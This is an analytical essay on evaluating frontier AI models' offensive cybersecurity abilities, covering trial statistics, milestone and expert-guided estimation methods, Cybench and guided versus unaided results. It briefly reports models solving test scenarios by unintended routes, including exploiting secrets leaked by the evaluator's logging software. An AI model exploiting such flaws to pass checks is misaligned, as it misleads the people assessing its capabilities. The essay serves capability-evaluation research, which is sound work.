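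Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, fit the explanation. Irregular did not make full use of the extra windows, and it found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse. The newer model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium ones and 1 hard one. But Irregular used different tasks from OpenAI's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

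Persistence can also affect test results. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often stopped early because it gave up or asked for hints, which its instructions did not allow, so Irregular restarted it. A restart gives the model no information about the task, but it does part of what a human supervisor would do. OpenAI likewise attributes GPT-5.5's higher pass rate on Cyber Range to its persistence. Evaluators comparing how much help two models need therefore have to give both the same time, memory and restarts.

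### What zero successes show

A short run of failures proves little about whether a model can do a task. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that uses a browser and other tools, failed Simple Privilege Escalation in all 16 unaided trials. When OpenAI tested it again for the August system card, it succeeded in one of 30 trials. OpenAI attributes the higher score to the larger number of trials.

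The arithmetic supports this. If the true success rate is 1 in 30, the chance of 16 failures in a row is

(1 − 1/30)^16 ≈ 58%

So the July result was more likely than not even if the system's ability never changed. At the usual 95% confidence level, 16 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as about 17%, the value of p for which (1 − p)^16 = 0.05. Even a much lower rate would be useful to an attacker who could easily repeat an attempt.

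Thirty failures would lower the upper limit on the success rate only to about 10%. The single success in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 17%. GPT-5-thinking-mini solved the same scenario unaided twice in 30 trials, but the difference between one success and two could easily be chance.

Since November 2025, OpenAI has reported each scenario only as a pass or a fail over 16 trials. The chance of a pass depends on the underlying success rate:

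| Success rate per trial | Chance of a pass in 16 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 1 in 30 | 42% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% |

Two models with the same success rate of 1 in 30 would receive different results almost half the time. A model also passes whether it succeeds once or every time, even though OpenAI lists reliability among the skills that serious attacks require.

Luck may explain some of the reversals in OpenAI's tables. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed a scenario called Financial Capital, but GPT-5.2 failed it a month later. GPT-5.2-Codex also failed it, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed Firewall Evasion, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it again. The models also differ in training, so some reversals may be real. Publishing the number of successes would help readers tell which reversals are real and which are luck.

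The same problem affects longer tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack that it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and the best result for any model was 3 of 10. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not complete it. If GPT-5.4 had GPT-5.5's observed success rate of 10%, it would still fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. The token limit matters too, since the institute found that performance was still improving at the maximum of 100 million tokens per attempt.

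### Estimating success rates too low to observe

Measuring rare successes directly takes many attempts. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate low success rates from guided runs.

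The first divides a task into milestones. The evaluator tests each one separately, starting from a state in which the earlier ones are already complete, and multiplies the success rates. Suppose a model completes three successive milestones 50%, 10% and 20% of the time. The estimated rate for the whole task is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%

With 30 trials per milestone, the evaluator would expect 15, 3 and 6 successes, enough for a rough estimate. If the evaluator spent those 90 trials on the whole task instead, they would have a 40% chance of seeing no successes.

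Unlike Scaffolded Task Design, this method does not require the model to complete the last step in every trial. That would be useful for Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that the UK institute also uses. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, no model had solved the simulation's seven steps. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos both got stuck on ordinary computer systems before they reached the control system, so their failures don't show whether they could have attacked it. An evaluator could find out by starting the models after the earlier steps.

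The second method keeps an expert involved throughout. At each step the model proposes several actions, and the expert chooses the best one. Phuong and colleagues measure this help in bits, the unit of information. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among N of them carries

log₂ N bits

An expert who chooses one of eight proposals supplies three bits of information, so three such choices supply nine. Counting bits puts different tasks on one scale and suggests an estimate of the unaided success rate. If only one of the eight proposals would have worked each time, a model choosing at random would succeed with probability (1/8)³ = 2⁻⁹, or 1 in 512.

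The estimate is too low when several proposals would have worked. If four of the eight were good enough at each step, the model would succeed unaided with probability (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. But because the expert still chose one proposal out of eight each time, counting three full bits per choice would again give 1 in 512, which is too low by a factor of 64.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone and expert methods on tasks where they could also measure the true success rate. Both methods gave less variable estimates than counting successes, but the estimates were biased. The milestone method underestimated the rate on many realistic tasks because it assumes the model will follow the evaluator's route. The expert method underestimated the rate on every task, and by more than the milestone method did. Højmark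 and colleagues attribute this to how the expert method discounts for the expert's choices.

In a safety test, an underestimate is the more dangerous error because it can make a model look further from a harmful ability than it is. The number of bits can still be a useful record of how much an expert contributed, but before converting it into a success rate, evaluators should check how many of the rejected proposals would also have worked.

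OpenAI's results show that models do take unexpected routes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve a scenario called Leaked Token, but by a route the designers had not intended. After OpenAI removed that route, GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario. In two other scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets that OpenAI's logging software had exposed. Once OpenAI fixed the software, the model solved one of the two in the intended way and failed the other. Supplying the steps of the intended route would have shown little about how close a model was to succeeding by a different one.

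### Sub-questions in Cybench

*Cybench* (2024), a benchmark by Andy Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University, was an early large test of guidance on security tasks. It contains 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players find a hidden piece of text, the flag, by exploiting a weakness in a program or system.

Zhang and colleagues divided each task into a series of questions. An early question might be which file contains a weakness, and the final answer is the flag. The model received only the task in unguided runs, while in guided runs it worked through the questions in order. The researchers recorded how many questions it answered correctly and whether it found the flag.

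The questions did little to increase the number of complete solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 7 of the 40 flags without guidance and 6 with it, while GPT-4o found 5 without guidance and 7 with it. Claude answered about 44% of the individual questions, so the guided runs showed partial abilities that the number of flags did not.

One reason for the small effect is that the model still has to do each step itself when given sub-questions, and knowing where a weakness is helps little if it can't exploit it. The limits also differed, with 15 rounds of action in total for an unguided run and 5 per question for a guided run. A model that needed more than five rounds for the final question could fail in the guided run and succeed in the unguided one. With only 40 tasks, differences of one or two flags could also be due to chance.

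By November 2025, the best unguided score on Cybench had reached 82%. About 15 months after the original tests, a new model could therefore solve most of the tasks that the 2024 models had failed even with guidance. The guided failures reflected the abilities of those models under the limits of those tests, and would have been a poor basis for predicting how long the tasks would stay unsolved.

Other tests of short security tasks show the same pattern. OpenAI's score on its own capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had saturated the professional-level challenges, meaning they could no longer measure improvement.

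Success on short tasks did not immediately carry over to longer operations. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found strong performance on separate security tasks but no completed scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of longer operations. Irregular took this as a sign that the model could not reliably chain techniques together without human guidance. GPT-5.3-Codex also completed none, but the difficulty lasted only a few months. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of the 11 scenarios in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 solved 7 in April, with an average success rate of 26%.

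### Did the falling need for help give warning?

On Online Retailer, events followed the order one would hope for from an early warning. Within seven months, models went from needing partial code, to needing only a rough plan, to apparently needing no help. The success with the plan came three months before the first apparent unaided pass, and at a time when results on capture-the-flag challenges showed no progress. In August 2025, OpenAI found that neither GPT-5-thinking nor GPT-5-thinking-mini improved on earlier models in those challenges.

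The wider record is less convincing, because almost everything became solvable at about the same time. Cyber Range had five scenarios in August 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking-mini solved four of them when given a plan, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed the same four in November. The fifth, Taint Shared Content, is not among the mini model's reported successes, but by December OpenAI listed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as passing it too. A forecast based on the mini model's results with a plan would therefore have been right about four scenarios and wrong about the fifth. However, OpenAI had repaired the fifth scenario before the later pass, so the earlier failure may have been what METR calls spurious, meaning that a faulty test caused it.

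How reliably a model succeeded with the plan may have been more informative than whether it succeeded at all. With the plan, GPT-5-thinking-mini solved Simple Privilege Escalation consistently, but solved Basic Command and Control and Azure SSRF only a few times. Of the four models in the November table, three passed Simple Privilege Escalation, two passed Basic Command and Control, and one passed Azure SSRF. However, GPT-5-thinking-mini had already solved Simple Privilege Escalation twice unaided, so evaluators could have seen that this scenario was within reach without a guided test.

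Binary Exploitation is a second case in which newer models needed less help. Earlier models required exact technical details, while GPT-5.3-Codex required none. OpenAI cites this as one of several meaningful jumps in capability, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cybersecurity capability. But OpenAI published the guided and unaided results in the same system card, so the guided results gave outside readers no advance notice of the unaided ones.

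A better test of the warning would need many scenarios and a prediction made in advance. Evaluators could record each model's success rate at every level of help, then wait for the next few models and see which scenarios they solved unaided. They would then check whether the guided results predicted this better than simpler measures, such as the number of milestones reached unaided or the model's release date. Time, memory and the number of attempts would have to stay the same, since all three changed as results on Online Retailer improved.

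An unaided pass is also limited evidence about safety. OpenAI notes that its simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack, and fewer distractions than real networks. It therefore considers strong results on Cyber Range and its other two cybersecurity tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating as a precaution because it could no longer rule out High capability.

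OpenAI stopped reporting results with hints just as most of the original scenarios became solvable without them. Guided tests could still be useful on the newer, harder scenarios. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, failing only CA/DNS Hijacking, which every earlier model tested on it had also failed. OpenAI gives no result for that scenario with a plan or partial code, so readers can't tell from its system cards whether GPT-5.5 needed one hint or most of the solution.
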